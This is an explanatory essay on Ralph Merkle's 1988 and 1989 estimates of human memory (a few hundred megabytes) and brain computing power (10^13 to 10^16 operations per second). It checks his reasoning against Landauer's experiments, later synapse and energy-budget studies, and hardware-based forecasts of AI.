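# Ralph Merkle's 1988 and 1989 estimates of the human brain's memory and computing power

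## Who Merkle was and what the two articles tried to measure

The American computer scientist Ralph Merkle published two short articles in which he estimated the human brain's memory size and speed, as if the brain were a computer. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), he estimated that a person remembers somewhat over a billion (10^9) bits over a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he put the brain's raw computing power between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. People who wanted to predict when machines would match human intelligence used these figures, especially the speed estimate.

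### Merkle, the Foresight Institute and its newsletter

Merkle had made his name as one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Stanford Engineering's profile *Martin Hellman* credits the 1976 invention to Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and Merkle, who was Hellman's doctoral student. According to the Computer History Museum, Merkle worked after his doctorate for Elxsi, a small computer company in Silicon Valley, and from 1988 did research on nanotechnology, the attempt to build machines and materials atom by atom. By the time of the 1989 article he was at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto, California.

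Merkle was not a neuroscientist, and he did no experiments for either article. He took his biological figures mostly from textbooks and from one published review of memory experiments. But he had a serious interest in the brain, and in November 1989 Xerox issued his technical report *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, on using microscopes and computers to map the connections between nerve cells. In it he predicted that a complete map of a structure as large as the human brain was "only a few decades away".

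Both articles appeared in *Foresight Update*, the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit. K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute with James Bennett in 1986, the year Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* came out, to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its effects. AI was part of its programme from the start. The institute's history, *Part I – The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, describes artificial general intelligence and atomically precise manufacturing as the two central technologies, and Drexler hoped that machine intelligence would automate engineering design.

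The Foresight Institute published Merkle's memory article in *Foresight Update No 4* (1988). The same issue covered freezing tissue from endangered species, software for designing molecules, and hypertext publishing (documents joined by links, a few years before the web). Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, sat on the institute's board of advisers. The issue's correspondents included someone in the mathematics department of Marquette University who wanted hypertext for a personal computer, and a man in Michigan who was writing his own molecular graphics program and called himself a better programmer than chemist. These people had technical interests and a taste for long-range speculation, and some were professionals. The institute's *1989: The Conference That Started a Field* reports that the 150 invited participants at its first nanotechnology conference, in October 1989, came from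 places such as IBM, Bell Labs and the University of Tokyo. Merkle helped to recruit the speakers.

The memory article came out in No. 4, dated 15 October 1988, and the article on computing power in No. 6, in August 1989. The second article had appeared two months earlier on sci.nanotech, a discussion group on Usenet, the worldwide network of electronic bulletin boards. The text posted on 14 June broke off in the middle of the passage on nerve impulses. The group's moderator, J. Storrs Hall, posted the complete text on 16 June, with the same figures that the newsletter later printed.

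### What a byte or an operation means for a brain

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and a byte is eight bits. Singling out a seven-digit telephone number from ten million possibilities takes about 23 yes-or-no choices, so knowing the number counts as about 23 bits. Someone who cannot recite the number but reliably picks it out of a list of eight has shown three bits of knowledge. The count is the same whether ink, magnetised metal or nerve cells hold the number, so it makes sense to ask how many bytes a brain stores before anyone knows how it stores them.

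Speed has no such neutral unit. In the 1980s engineers rated computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, or in megaflops, millions of floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step on decimal numbers; the basic unit, one per second, is now usually written FLOP/s.) Merkle remarked that neither measure seemed quite appropriate for a brain and that "we need something new". He did not explain why, but an instruction is one of the steps a particular processor can carry out, and a nerve cell has no such set of steps. Nor does it do arithmetic on digits. Anyone who wants to estimate the brain's operations per second therefore has to choose some event in the brain to count as one operation.

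The brain's signalling cells are called neurons, and Merkle's textbook source gave between 10^10 and 10^12 of them. A typical neuron sends signals down a long fibre, the axon, as brief electrical pulses called nerve impulses. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the neuron passes signals to other cells. At rest, the inside of the neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside. As an impulse passes, sodium ions rush in and the inside briefly rises above zero. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath with gaps about every millimetre, called nodes of Ranvier. The impulse jumps from one gap to the next, and the axon renews it at each.

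Merkle considered two candidates for the brain's basic operation. The more familiar is the synapse operation, in which one signal passes through one synapse. The other came from computer engineering. As switching elements on a chip become smaller and cheaper, moving signals between them becomes a large part of the cost, and the brain too must carry signals from synapse to synapse. Merkle therefore proposed adding up the distance that all nerve impulses travel in a second. He measured it in jumps between neighbouring nodes of Ranvier, each about one millimetre, and called one jump a "Ranvier op". This unit is practical because the energy each jump uses can be calculated, and the brain's energy supply limits how many jumps can take place.

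The choice of unit can outweigh everything else in the estimate. Merkle's 1989 article assumes about 10^15 synapses. Spread over 10^10 to 10^12 neurons, that is between a thousand and a hundred thousand synapses per cell. Counting each firing of a neuron as one operation, instead of each signal through a synapse, would lower the total by that same factor. Merkle called synapse operations and Ranvier ops "quite low-level" and thought the addition of two continuously varying signals, his unit for the eye, was intuitively more powerful. He considered one synapse operation about equal to one Ranvier op, but he gave no rate for converting either into additions, and he stated his final range of 10^13 to 10^16 only in "operations".

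### Counting parts or measuring performance

A hardware estimate of the brain is based on a count of its parts or physical events, while a functional estimate is based on what a person or a piece of nervous tissue has been shown to do. An inspector could use either method to estimate how many meals a restaurant kitchen can produce in an evening. For a hardware estimate, she would count the burners and ovens, look up how fast each one cooks, and multiply. For a functional estimate, she would count the plates that come out on a busy night.

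Counting the brain's parts will usually overestimate its capacity, because some parts may be idle and several may store the same information. Measuring what people can do tends to underestimate it, since the brain may have capacity to spare and does a good deal of work that such measurements miss. Merkle himself wrote in 1988 that the brain is highly redundant, and that having a great many synapses does not show that all of them add to its memory. Estimates of the number of synapses also differed by a factor of a hundred, from 10^13 to 10^15. He praised the psychologist Thomas Landauer, whose measurements the article reports, for avoiding the "hardware guessing game" by testing what people retained. He also admitted that Landauer's tests had missed some things, such as what a person learns when learning to ride a bicycle.

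Ten months later, however, Merkle used hardware estimates in two of the three calculations in his 1989 article. In one he multiplies the number of synapses by their rate of operation, and in the other he divides the brain's energy supply by the energy that one Ranvier op uses. In the third he estimates the computation done by the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and multiplies it by the ratio of brain size to retina size. This calculation starts from function, but scaling from the retina to the whole brain requires a count of nerve cells.

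Merkle had some reason to change methods. A psychologist can test how much of a text somebody remembers, but no test of a whole person reveals how many operations the brain performed to produce the answer. The retina was one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose job researchers could describe well enough to estimate how much arithmetic it required.

### Why forecasters of AI wanted such numbers

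If the brain is a computer, it has a definite capacity, and a machine with that capacity ought to have enough hardware to do what a person does. Computers had been getting faster at a fairly regular rate for decades, so one could extend the trend to estimate the year when they would match the brain. A forecast that dates human-level AI in this way is a hardware-based timeline. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) Merkle cites, was already making such forecasts.

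Merkle treated the premise as more or less settled. In 1988 he wrote that most philosophers of consciousness and most AI researchers supported the comparison of brain and computer, and in 1989 that it had "gained general acceptance". He cited nobody for either claim. His forecast depended on the premise, but his memory estimate did not, since people retain information at some measurable rate whatever the brain turns out to be.

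Thomas Donaldson, who wrote software for parallel computers and had contributed to the same newsletter, pressed Merkle on this step. Donaldson suspected that the estimate of computing power might be off by as much as a factor of ten, but he called that trivia and asked what the number's significance was. Merkle's answer, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), reached sci.nanotech on 28 June from a mailing list on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Merkle wrote that the most important implication was that hardware able to outperform the human brain by a large margin would exist "in the not-too-distant future".

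Donaldson had objected that somebody would still have to write the software and work out how to connect the parts. Merkle agreed, but expected people to solve both problems. At a minimum, he thought, they could one day image a brain in molecular detail, find out what each small region does, and then reproduce the regions and their connections without understanding the overall pattern. He thought it more likely that brain research and ordinary AI programming would each supply part of the answer.

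Donaldson also objected that a single figure for speed is a poor measure of what a machine can do, because a computer built for one problem may be very slow at another. Merkle accepted this point about computers but denied that it mattered much here. He argued that for any task people already perform, the brain is proof that a system of its size can do it. A device with a million times the brain's raw capacity, if engineers designed it for that task, should therefore do it a million times faster, or do a million such tasks at once.

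This is a good argument, but it depends on a condition that Merkle mentions only in a parenthesis, that the engineers can look at the brain's design and take its good ideas. Without the design, the estimate shows how big a machine would need to be, but not when anyone will know how to make it think. Merkle's own writing from the period supports this. He ended the 1988 article by suggesting that a device with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* he wrote more bluntly that after decades of research, common-sense intelligence in machines seemed no closer, and that the solution might come tomorrow or take decades or longer. He was sure it would come eventually, because evolution had already produced intelligence.

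He still thought the number worth publishing. He worried that an intelligent machine would do more or less what its makers had built it to do, rather than turn on them, and that the people who set its tasks might not be people "we like very much". He wanted readers to think about that before such machines existed, but first they had to believe the machines were possible.

Merkle stated his margins of error in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In the 1989 article, he gave a margin only for the energy calculation, not for the final range.

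| Article | Question | Method | Result | Stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, October 1988 | How much information does human memory hold? | Functional estimate: Landauer's measured rate of about two bits per second, continued over a lifetime | Somewhat over 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes | Probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude |
| Merkle, August 1989 | How many operations can the brain perform each second? | Synapse count, retina scale-up and energy limit | 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second | Energy limit (2 × 10^15 Ranvier ops per second) unlikely to be wrong by more than an order of magnitude |

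## How Merkle reached a few hundred megabytes for human memory

Before giving his own figure in 1988, Merkle reviewed the published estimates, which were all far larger. The largest, 10^20 bits, came from *The Computer and the Brain* (1958) by the mathematician John von Neumann, and is really an estimate of all the nerve impulses a brain conducts in a lifetime. Seventy years contain about 2.2 billion seconds, so 10^20 impulses works out to 45 billion a second, or four or five a second from each of 10^10 neurons. That rate is plausible, but the total equals the size of memory only if every impulse permanently stores a bit, and impulses may pass through the brain without being stored, as conversations do through a telephone exchange. Merkle thought the number "almost certainly larger than the true answer".

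Some researchers find it plausible that the brain keeps every bit of sensory input, though memory scholars disagree about this, according to *Graceful forgetting* (2025). But even a complete record would not require 10^20 bits. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses take in about 10^9 bits per second, which comes to roughly 1.5 × 10^18 bits over 70 years of waking life.

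The other estimates allowed a few bits for each of the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synapses. Merkle distrusted them partly because of redundancy. If a thousand synapses together store one item, counting each synapse separately overstates memory a thousandfold, and nobody in 1988 knew how many synapses stored each item.

### Landauer's experiments

Merkle preferred the measurements of Landauer, who worked at Bell Communications Research. The company had close ties to Bell Labs, where Claude Shannon had begun information theory to work out how much information a telephone line can carry. Landauer treated human memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared the information that went in with what came out.

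For *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Landauer analysed experiments by himself and others in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. The experimenters tested them after delays of minutes to days. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple-choice, so that even someone with a vague memory of the material could pick the right answer. An intelligent person can get some of these questions right without having seen the material, so the experimenters often gave the same test to a second group who hadn't seen it. The difference between the two groups' scores showed how much the first group had remembered.

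Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe one way Landauer converted a score into a number of bits. He imagined that the brain assigns each picture a random string of ones and zeros, and asked how long the string would have to be to match people's accuracy. The shorter the strings, the more often a new picture will happen to share one with an old picture, and the viewer will mistake it for one already seen.

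We can try this out on a 1967 experiment by Roger Shepard. According to the psychologist Lionel Standing, people looked at 612 pictures for about six seconds each, and immediately afterwards they could pick the familiar picture out of a pair 98% of the time. Suppose they make mistakes only when the new picture's code matches a stored one, so that both pictures seem familiar and they have to guess. Half of those guesses will be right, so a 2% error rate means that codes matched in about 4% of pairs. If each code has *b* bits, there are 2^*b* possible codes, and the probability that a new picture's code matches one of the 612 stored codes is about 612/2^*b*. Setting this equal to 0.04 gives about 15,000 possible codes, or just under 14 bits per picture. Dividing by six seconds gives 2.3 bits per second.

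Mollica and Piantadosi report Landauer's own range as 10 to 14 bits per item. Merkle called it remarkable that people remembered "very nearly two bits per second" whether the material was visual, verbal or musical. He considered the result fairly robust because it drew on the work of many different experimenters.

This rate may be too low, however. Fourteen bits is the least a viewer would need to pass that test, and a test with more similar pictures might show that viewers remember more. The viewing time was also partly the experimenter's choice. If Shepard's viewers would have done as well after three seconds per picture, the same calculation would give nearly five bits per second. Agreement across several kinds of material is weaker evidence for the rate if the experimenters presented all of it at a comfortable pace.

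### From two bits a second to a lifetime

Merkle did not show how he got from the rate to the total, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. Sixteen waking hours contain 57,600 seconds. At two bits per second, a person would store 115,200 bits a day and about 42 million a year. Over 70 years, that comes to 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or roughly 370 megabytes.

That fits Merkle's "few hundred megabytes" well, but his "somewhat over" 10^9 bits less well, since 10^9 bits is only 125 megabytes. Merkle didn't say how many hours or years he had in mind. The most likely explanation for the poorer fit is that he rounded towards Landauer's own estimates, which came out around 10^9 bits by several methods. In one method, Landauer used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed about 30 to 50 bits for each word.

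Forgetting also explains some of the difference. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), says Landauer based his figure on rates of learning and forgetting. Simply multiplying a lifetime by two bits per second, by contrast, means assuming that people keep for decades whatever they still remember after some days. If, for example, a person added 42 million bits every year but lost 4% of the existing stock, the total after 70 years would be about 10^9 bits instead of 2.9 × 10^9.

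The multiplication also assumes that people meet new material all day at the pace of a memory experiment. Most people spend much of the day in familiar rooms, doing familiar things, which again suggests a lower total. The omissions Merkle admitted mostly suggest a higher one. Besides skills such as riding a bicycle, the estimate leaves out working memory, which holds things briefly while a person is using them. A factor of three in either direction is still well within his margin of error.

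### Whether Landauer had measured a capacity

A more serious difficulty is that Merkle described Landauer as having measured "the actual functional capacity of human memory". In 1988, the year of Merkle's article, Lawrence Hunter published a critique of Landauer's study, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, in the journal *Cognitive Science*. Landauer titled his reply, also from 1988, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. On that reading, 10^9 bits is roughly what an adult has in memory. The estimate does not show how much more the same brain could have held, or how much tissue it takes to hold that amount.

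Later research needs the same sorting, because some of it measures the content of memory, some the rate at which people handle information, and some the capacity of the tissue. Dudai (1997) wrote in *How Big Is Human-Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough* that science had provided "only a very partial answer" to the question of how much people remember.

### Later measurements of content

The closest successor to Landauer's picture data is an experiment that Brady, Konkle and colleagues reported in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). They showed people pictures of 2,500 objects and then tested them with pairs of one old and one new picture. People chose correctly 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another example of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state,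 such as open instead of closed. The random-code conversion gives 13.8 bits per picture, which is within Landauer's range.

This supports Landauer's conversion at a larger scale, but despite the paper's title it does not find an upper limit. The Psychologist quotes Brady and colleagues as writing that they had raised "only the lower bound of what is possible". People's success with near-identical pictures also suggests that they remember more about each object than the code calculation measures, since the calculation assumes that any confusion between two pictures is random. At 13.8 bits each, the measured total for 2,500 pictures is only about four kilobytes.

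Mollica and Piantadosi instead estimated how much information an English-speaking adult must have learned to know the language. For each part of the language, they subtracted a learner's remaining uncertainty after learning it from their uncertainty before. Their best guess for the total was 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes. The sounds of English take up about 750 bits and its grammar about 700. The spoken forms of 40,000 words and idioms take up 400,000 bits, and knowledge of roughly how common each word is takes up another 80,000, which they estimated from an experiment with 251 people.

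Almost all of the rest, 12 million bits, is word meaning, which is also the least certain part. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a position in a space of 300 dimensions and allowed one bit per dimension. They took the figure of 300 from a 1997 paper by Landauer and Susan Dumais, so their result is not entirely independent of Landauer's work. Under other assumptions, the total for the language ranged from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

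Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 12.5 million bits is consistent with Merkle's. Spread over 18 years, it comes to about 1,900 bits a day, which a person storing two bits per second would take in within 16 minutes. But language then accounts for only around 1% of Merkle's 10^9 bits. They left out several things that speakers know, such as which words tend to follow one another and how particular people talk. Even so, most of a memory as large as Merkle's would have to consist of things other than English, such as faces, places, events and facts about the world.

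### Measurements of rate

Zheng and Meister studied how quickly people take in and act on information and found a rate of about 10 bits per second across a wide range of activities. An advanced typist, for example, makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Their figures from memory contests are the closest to what Landauer measured. One record holder studied pages of binary digits for five minutes and correctly recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so this competitor took in nearly 18 bits per second, and had to remember the order until at least five minutes after first seeing the cards. These champions used practised techniques on material they intended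 to recall. If they can take in 5 to 18 bits per second and remember them for some minutes, Landauer's two bits per second for ordinary people over longer delays looks about right, perhaps a little generous.

One reported case would be an exception. In 1970 a researcher described a subject who could combine two patterns of random dots into a single three-dimensional image, even though each eye had seen its pattern on a different day. To do this with 10,000 dots viewed for two minutes, the subject would have had to memorize nearly 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report, chiefly because no supporting study followed.

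Their rate includes only differences that alter the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, so hitting another key counts as information but hitting the same key slightly harder does not. In a published comment, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. In their view, such control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person handles.

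Merkle's bicycle example makes the same point. A rider makes a stream of small corrections without thinking about them, and neither a typing speed nor a multiple-choice test measures what the rider has learned. But this objection is about how fast the nervous system controls movement, and it doesn't follow that a skill takes up a lot of memory. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning can involve very little information. When experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, the kittens' visual wiring adapted, but Zheng and Meister calculate that the change in the range of angles amounted to only about two bits. The kitten example doesn't settle whether the same holds for balance and movement.

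### What the tissue could hold

The best-known later work on capacity concerns single synapses. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues examined electron-microscope images of thin slices from three adult rats' hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming new memories. They measured synapses on spines, which are small knobs on the receiving branches of a neuron. Larger spines have stronger synapses.

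Some axons touched the same branch twice. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. In 17 pairs the spine heads were nearly identical, with a typical variation of about 8% in volume. Over the whole sample, the largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. That range fits about 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time, and specifying one of 26 takes 4.7 bits.

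Bartol and colleagues gave no total for the brain, and they wanted measurements from other regions before extending the finding, but Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reported a capacity of around a quadrillion (10^15) bytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that capacity would require 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than the highest count Merkle quoted. With 10^14 synapses, a common rough figure, the capacity would be about 60 terabytes.

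A 2023 follow-up, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used a different statistical method and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, it found 2.7 to 2.8 bits, which is within a factor of two of the earlier study's figure. The estimated capacity is still far larger than Landauer's figure. The 2023 study also estimated that spines store 1 to 1.5 × 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer. At that density, two or three cubic millimetres could hold the 370 megabytes.

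All of these totals assume that the brain stores its memories in synapses. Most neuroscientists think it does, but *Graceful forgetting* lists other candidates, including RNA and the branches of neurons, that might store much more information. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) points out that most spines in the hippocampus last about two weeks, while memories can last a lifetime, and speculates that the cell nucleus stores memories instead. Merkle's complaint about guesses based on hardware is therefore still partly valid, even though measurements of synapses have become much better.

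### Whether a human-level device needed little more hardware

Merkle ended by suggesting that existing hardware was nearly enough for a device with human abilities. This was reasonable if the device only had to store what Landauer measured, since an ordinary compact disc could already hold more than 370 megabytes. But the suggestion assumes that the device would need only about as much memory as its knowledge would fill, which Landauer doubted. In the abstract of the 1986 paper, he speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's hardware capacity is large compared with what it functionally stores.

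By later estimates, the brain has more than ten thousand times the capacity it seems to need. Cook restates a comparison by Zheng and Meister in which 10^14 synapses at about five bits each could hold some 50 terabytes, while even a person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a hundred years would collect less than four gigabytes.

Merkle could answer that the surplus is redundancy, which a well-designed machine would not need, but nobody has shown how much of it a machine could safely drop. Experience with text compression, where a program has to predict language to store it compactly, gives some support to Landauer. Mahoney notes that the working model inside a good compressor usually takes up many times more memory than the compressed text, because a program can use extra memory to save time. A machine with 10^9 bits of knowledge might likewise need far more than 10^9 bits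 of memory to use it quickly. The 1988 article also contains no estimate of processing speed, and without one Merkle could not say how much hardware the device would need.

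## How Merkle reached 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second

In 1989 Merkle estimated the brain's computing speed, which his memory article had not done. Most of the 1989 article is about the energy limit, and the synapse count and the scale-up from the retina take only a few lines each.

### Counting synapses

To estimate computing power from the synapse count, Merkle multiplied roughly 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second each and got 10^16 synapse operations per second.

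The rate of 10 impulses per second now looks much too high. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) calculated how often neurons in the human cortex can fire on the energy available. He started with the cortex's glucose consumption, subtracted the energy used for everything except signalling, and divided the rest by the energy needed for one impulse. This gave an average of 0.16 impulses per second. At 1.8 per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second more than the whole body. Even when Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the energy needed per impulse, the sustainable rate rose only to 0.94 per second.

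Lennie's figures imply about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex. These would receive about 5 × 10^13 signals per second at an average rate of 0.16 impulses per second, or about 3 × 10^14 at 0.94. Synapses elsewhere in the brain add to this total, but they would have to receive nearly all the brain's signals to bring it close to 10^16.

### Scaling up from the retina

The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million fibres in the optic nerve, each the axon of one ganglion cell. A typical ganglion cell compares the light falling on a small spot with the light in the ring around it. Merkle assumed that each comparison takes about 100 additions of continuously varying signals and that the cell makes about 100 comparisons a second, citing a private communication from the computer-vision researcher Tom Binford. That gives 10,000 additions per second for each fibre and 10^10 for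 the whole retina.

The textbook Merkle used gave about 10^8 nerve cells in the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 in the brain. The brain therefore has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells and should perform 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. He noted that this agreed well with the estimate by Moravec, who had worked through the same approach in more detail.

This result spans a factor of 100 only because the number of neurons was uncertain, and biologists have since narrowed that number down. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) uses a count of 86 billion. With that count, the brain has 860 times as many cells as the retina, and the estimate becomes about 9 × 10^12 operations per second.

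The assumption that a brain cell does about as much work as a retinal cell is harder to defend. Merkle's numbers work out to 100 additions per second for each retinal cell, but most of those cells are light receptors, which have little to add up. By Lennie's figures, an average cortical neuron has about 17,500 synapses and receives some 2,800 signals per second. If receiving a signal counts as one addition, scaling up from the retina greatly underestimates the cortex's computation.

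### The energy of a nerve impulse

Merkle's energy calculation required the power available to the brain and the energy used in one Ranvier op, in which a nerve impulse jumps about a millimetre along a myelinated fibre. He took the brain's power consumption as 25 watts and rounded it down to 10 watts because a significant part of the energy does no useful computing.

To find the energy of a jump, he treated the fibre's membrane as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge on either side of an insulating layer. Capacitance, measured in farads, is the charge it holds per volt. The calculation then runs as follows:

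- Nerve membrane has a capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, so a node of Ranvier with an area of 30 square micrometres has 3 × 10^-13 farads.
- The myelinated stretch between two nodes is 500 times longer than the node, but myelin makes its capacitance about 250 times lower for the same area. It therefore has twice the node's capacitance, or 6 × 10^-13 farads.
- Together they have 9 × 10^-13 farads.
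- The voltage driving sodium into the cell is 0.11 volts: 60 millivolts from the resting potential, and the equivalent of another 50 because sodium is more concentrated outside.
- The stored energy is ½ × capacitance × voltage², or ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11², which is about 5 × 10^-15 joules.

The impulse discharges this capacitor, and the cell must recharge it. Ten watts is ten joules per second, which is enough energy for at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle called this an upper bound because he had assumed small nodes, and because larger fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy.

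### How three results became one range

The final range of 10^13 to 10^16 runs from the middle of the retina result to the synapse count. The energy limit gives only a ceiling of 2 × 10^15, although the article's title suggests that the whole range follows from it. Merkle did not explain why he used the middle of the retina result rather than its lower end, which would have made the range 10^12 to 10^16. He was not surprised that the retina result was lower than the synapse count, since he considered an addition more powerful than a synapse operation.

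Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) restates Merkle's figures of 10 watts, 5 × 10^-15 joules per operation and 2 × 10^15 operations per second. It adds that Merkle thought these operations were about equal in number to synapse operations, and then gives his range of 10^13 to 10^16. It mentions neither the retina nor the separate synapse count, so a reader could easily think Merkle derived the thousandfold range from energy alone.

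### What an impulse really costs

The cell uses more energy per impulse than the capacitor stores. After an impulse, molecular pumps push the sodium back out, and they run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Merkle did not calculate the energy the pumps use, but we can from his figures. A capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads at 0.11 volts holds about 10^-13 coulombs of charge, which is about 6 × 10^5 sodium ions. A pump moves three ions per ATP molecule, so removing them all takes about 2 × 10^5 molecules. At roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules each (Sandberg rounds this to 10^-19), the total is 1.7 × 10^-14 joules, about three times Merkle's figure. Part of the difference arises because the pumps move every ion against the full voltage, while the average voltage as a capacitor charges is only half the final one.

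More sodium also enters than the minimum needed to change the voltage. To account for this, researchers used to multiply the minimum by four, a figure from the squid giant axon. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced it with 1.24, measured in mammalian cortical neurons.

Merkle's fibre also differs considerably from those in a brain. Arancibia-Cárcamo, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Node of Ranvier length as a potential regulator*, measured myelinated axons in rats. The nodes on these axons have an area of two or three square micrometres, about a tenth of Merkle's. But they are much closer together, about 140 micrometres apart in the optic nerve and 80 in the cortex, so an impulse crosses 7 to 12 of them in a millimetre. These differences partly cancel, and the rat measurements imply a capacitance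 of roughly 2 × 10^-12 farads per millimetre, a little over twice Merkle's value.

Neishabouri and Faisal (2011), in *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons*, modelled a human fibre one micrometre across, from outside the brain. Their result works out at about a million ATP molecules per millimetre. The fine branches of axons within the cortex often have no myelin, and these use the most energy. Lennie's budget puts their use at about eight million ATP molecules per millimetre, or two and a half million after Howarth and colleagues' correction for sodium.

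| Fibre and method | Joules per millimetre | Total distance 10 watts would pay for each second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle's fibre, energy stored in the capacitor | 5 × 10^-15 | 2 × 10^15 mm |
| Merkle's fibre, cost of pumping | 1.7 × 10^-14 | 6 × 10^14 mm |
| Rat fibres of Arancibia-Cárcamo and colleagues, pumping with 24% extra sodium | 5 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^14 mm |
| Neishabouri and Faisal's model | 8 × 10^-14 | 1 × 10^14 mm |
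| Cortical axon without myelin, from Lennie, corrected | 2 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^13 mm |

Merkle thought his figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. This was about right for myelinated fibres, and all the corrections reduce the number of jumps, as he expected.

### How many synapses a millimetre serves

To compare Ranvier ops with synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which he said textbooks did not normally give. He estimated it from the time a person takes to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. Crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. The signal travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. Merkle concluded that a signal passes one synapse per millimetre, and so that one Ranvier op is about equal to one synapse operation.

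This follows one signal along one path, but an axon branches and passes its impulse to thousands of other cells at once, so most of the connections the signal crosses are left out.

Measured spacings are much smaller. Synapses form at small swellings on the axon called boutons. In the visual cortex of cats, *A biological blueprint for the axons of superficial layer pyramidal cells* reports average gaps of 17 to 28 micrometres, or about 35 to 60 boutons per millimetre. For rat cortex, *Morphological Characteristics of Electrophysiologically Characterized Layer Vb Pyramidal Cells* gives 200 to 220 boutons per millimetre. Lennie's figure for human cortex is 17,500 synapses on 100 millimetres of axon, or 175 per millimetre.

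Multiplying Merkle's 2 × 10^15 by 175 would be a mistake, though, because the branches that carry most of the synapses are also the ones that use the most energy, and the synapses use energy too. We can avoid the problem by starting with the energy used by a whole impulse, including its effects on the cells that receive it. Lennie puts this at 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules for a human cortical neuron, about 3.3 times the figure for a rodent, which BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* quotes as 7.1 × 10^8. Divided among 17,500 synapses, the human figure comes to about 1.1 × 10^-14 joules per synapse. Ten watts would then power about 9 × 10^14 synapse operations per second.

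That is a little under half of Merkle's number. He greatly underestimated both the energy a millimetre of axon uses and the number of synapses it has, and the two errors nearly cancel. Largely by luck, his energy-based upper limit on synapse operations is therefore more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

### Whether ten watts is the right amount

Merkle guessed when he rounded 25 watts down to 10, but this matters less than the other steps, since using all 25 would raise the ceiling only to 5 × 10^15 operations per second. Later energy budgets provide a check. Howarth and colleagues' budget for rat cortex assigns 60% of the energy to impulses and synapses, which would be 15 of Merkle's 25 watts. The rest goes to housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out molecules (25%), and to keeping cells at their resting potential (15%). Lennie's budget for human cortex assigns impulses and synapses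 only about 14%, or 3.5 watts. Merkle's 10 watts lies between the two, though it is unclear how well either percentage applies to the whole brain.

Merkle also assigned all 10 watts to impulses and none to synapses. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, assigned 47% of signalling energy in rodents to impulses and 34% to their effects on receiving cells. With the newer sodium figure, Howarth and colleagues changed these shares to 21% and 50%. A 2025 review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, also says that the older energy budgets overestimated the energy used by impulses and may have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle the packets that hold their chemical signals.

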